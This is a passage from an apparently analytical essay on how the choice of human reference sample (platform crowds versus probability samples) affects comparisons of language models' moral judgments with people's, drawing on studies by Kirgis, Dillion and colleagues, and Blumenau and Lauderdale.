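If one adult in a hundred would join the platform, the crowd's average rating differs from the population's by 99% of the difference between the average ratings of joiners and everyone else. The same relationship holds within each matched group. This error doesn't depend on the number of participants, so recruiting more people from the same platform doesn't reduce it.

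The noise floor can't reveal a skew shared by Connect's users either. Both random halves of Dillion and colleagues' sample came from Connect, so any such skew cancels when the halves are compared. The noise floor measures only the uncertainty about what Connect's users think.

### Two crowds rating the same acts

At least four of Schröder and colleagues' 30 scenarios come word for word from Mickelberg and colleagues' corpus, so two separate crowds rated them.

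| What Person X did | Mickelberg and colleagues: mean | Schröder and colleagues: mean | GPT-4o-mini: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left children alone in a hot car for two hours | −3.56 | −3.35 | −3.90 |
| Shook a crying baby until it nearly died | −3.55 | −3.49 | −4.00 |
| Spread a false rumor about a colleague's past | −3.09 | −3.14 | −3.85 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | −2.08 | −2.36 | −3.47 |

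The two crowds' averages over the four acts are −3.07 and −3.09. Their average ratings of individual acts differ by up to 0.28 points, which is within sampling error, even though the two questions were worded slightly differently. GPT-4o-mini's ratings are on average 0.74 points lower than the first crowd's and 0.72 lower than the second's, so it rates these acts more harshly whichever crowd is the reference.

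The spread within items matched less closely. The standard deviations average 1.39 in the first crowd and 1.63 in the second, and the second crowd's is larger for every act. A model that reproduced the first crowd's disagreement exactly would have understated the second's by about 15%.

Four acts are too few for a meaningful correlation, and all four are bad. Both crowds were also Americans on Prolific, so their agreement shows that ratings from one platform are reproducible, but not that they match the public's. Testing that would require a crowd and a probability sample to rate the same acts, using the same question and scale. Dillion and colleagues used both kinds of sample in 2026, but on different questions. With 200 raters per act in each sample and a standard deviation of 1.6, the 95% confidence interval for the gap on a single act would extend about 0.3 points either way, which is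 precise enough to detect a half-point difference.

### Moral Foundations Vignettes

One comparison of models with human averages shows which conclusions depend on the human reference. It uses vignettes based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. Six groups of vignettes describe violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, with one concern per group. A seventh group describes acts that are merely odd, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

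In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies. The models answered on the original raters' scale, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), so a difference in the question can't explain gaps between the model and human ratings. Kirgis subtracted the average human rating from each model's rating and averaged the differences by type of violation.

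The models ranked the types of violation roughly as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, particularly with OpenAI's models. Kirgis concluded that most models overvalue the concerns that liberals emphasize and undervalue those that conservatives emphasize. He also found that a company's larger and more capable models tend to be farther from the human ratings.

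For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely answers by its probability and added the products. The printed formula does not divide by the total probability of those three answers, so any probability on other answers lowers the score. If other answers had 5% of the probability, a rating of 2 would become 1.9. The other models' scores are averages of ten answers and don't have this bias.

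The Qualtrics raters were not a nationally representative sample of Americans, although Kirgis describes them as one. The selection excluded everyone over 40 and fixed equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Kirgis cautions that a single Qualtrics sample makes strong conclusions difficult, and recommends combining several human samples.

The two restrictions probably differ in how much they affect the ratings. In the developers' second study, which used the same age limit and balance, political ideology correlated with ratings of liberty violations at −.14. Moving the sample's average ideology by a quarter of a standard deviation would therefore change the liberty ratings by about 0.035 standard deviations, which is negligible. The age limit could matter much more. If people over 40 make up 60% of adults and rate loyalty violations half a point more severely than younger people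 do, the population's average loyalty rating would be 0.3 points higher than the sample's. The models' gap on loyalty would then be larger than Kirgis reported. If older people are more lenient, the gap would be smaller.

How much a different reference would change depends on the conclusion:

- If the public were half a point more severe about everything, the gaps on care, fairness and liberty would shrink, and any gap of less than half a point would change sign. The claim that models judge these violations more harshly than people could therefore be wrong.
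- The claim that models put more weight on care relative to loyalty than people do would survive any uniform shift. It would fail only if the public differed from the sample by different amounts on care and on loyalty.
- The claim that larger models are farther from people depends on where people are. If the public were more lenient about loyalty than the sample, the larger models might be closer to it than the smaller ones.
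- Differences between companies, or between a company's smaller and larger models, don't involve human ratings at all.

### National samples and comparisons in pairs

Later data on many of the same vignettes support the ranking. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, asked 2,375 people in the United States and 1,598 in the United Kingdom which of two violations was worse. They used 74 slightly reworded vignettes, and each person compared six pairs. The polling company YouGov supplied demographic weights and respondents from its volunteer panel, so even this is a weighted crowd and not a probability sample.

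In both countries, people on average judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse than violations of authority and loyalty. The original ratings show the same order, although they came from different people, with an age limit, and were collected years earlier. Weighting did not substantively change the estimates.

These data can't test the levels. Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated a severity for each violation with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons:

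log-odds that people judge A worse than B = severity of A − severity of B (plus a constant that allows for ties)

Paired comparisons, like correlations, are unaffected by a uniform shift in severity. If the public judged every violation half a point more severely, the differences between violations would stay the same, and so would the predicted choices. Paired comparisons can still reveal an uneven shift, such as people becoming more severe about loyalty but not about care.

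The severity rankings from these choices correlated strongly between liberals and conservatives, even between people at opposite ends of the political scale. Recruiting too many liberals is therefore unlikely to change a model's correlation with human ratings much on concrete acts, at least when the set of acts is varied.

### Questions about values instead of acts

Political makeup matters more when questions concern general principles. In a second experiment, Blumenau and Lauderdale asked 2,321 Americans to compare statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about concerns such as whether someone was harmed or showed a lack of respect for authority. Liberals' and conservatives' rankings correlated much less than they had for the vignettes. A crowd with an unusual political mix could therefore misrepresent the public's values even if it rates everyday acts much as the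 public does.

Family values are closer to this second kind of question, and the human reference for them was a probability sample. The International Social Survey Programme's standards also forbid survey teams from replacing people who decline with people who are more willing. In Dillion and colleagues' 2026 study, the correlations between models and people were .50 to .68 on these questions, compared with .93 to .97 on the moral scenarios.

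The two comparisons differed in more than the human reference, so we can't conclude from them that models agree with crowds and not with populations. The questions, scales and models also differed, and the researchers asked the survey models to estimate the average answer of a described sample but asked the scenario models for their own ratings.

Suppose a model correlated at .60 with the probability sample's answers to the survey questions but would have correlated at .95 with a crowd's answers. The bound implies that the crowd and the probability sample could then correlate with each other at no more than .82. That would be surprisingly low for ratings of concrete acts that range from very good to very bad, but it is conceivable for opinions about family life. The choice of reference could therefore explain a small or a large part of the drop from .95 to .60. Giving the same survey questions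 to a crowd would show how much.

Comparisons of levels between countries depend even more on the sample. In the 48-country study that Zewail and Figueroa describe, models underestimated people's moral concern in some countries, including Morocco. Random sampling error is small, with an average of about 1,900 respondents per country, but the direction of each country's gap depends on whether its respondents resemble its public. A model asked to answer as an average Moroccan gives the same estimate whoever took part. If the Moroccan participants were more morally concerned than Moroccans in general, the model's underestimate would be smaller than it appeared, and its estimate could even be accurate for the country.
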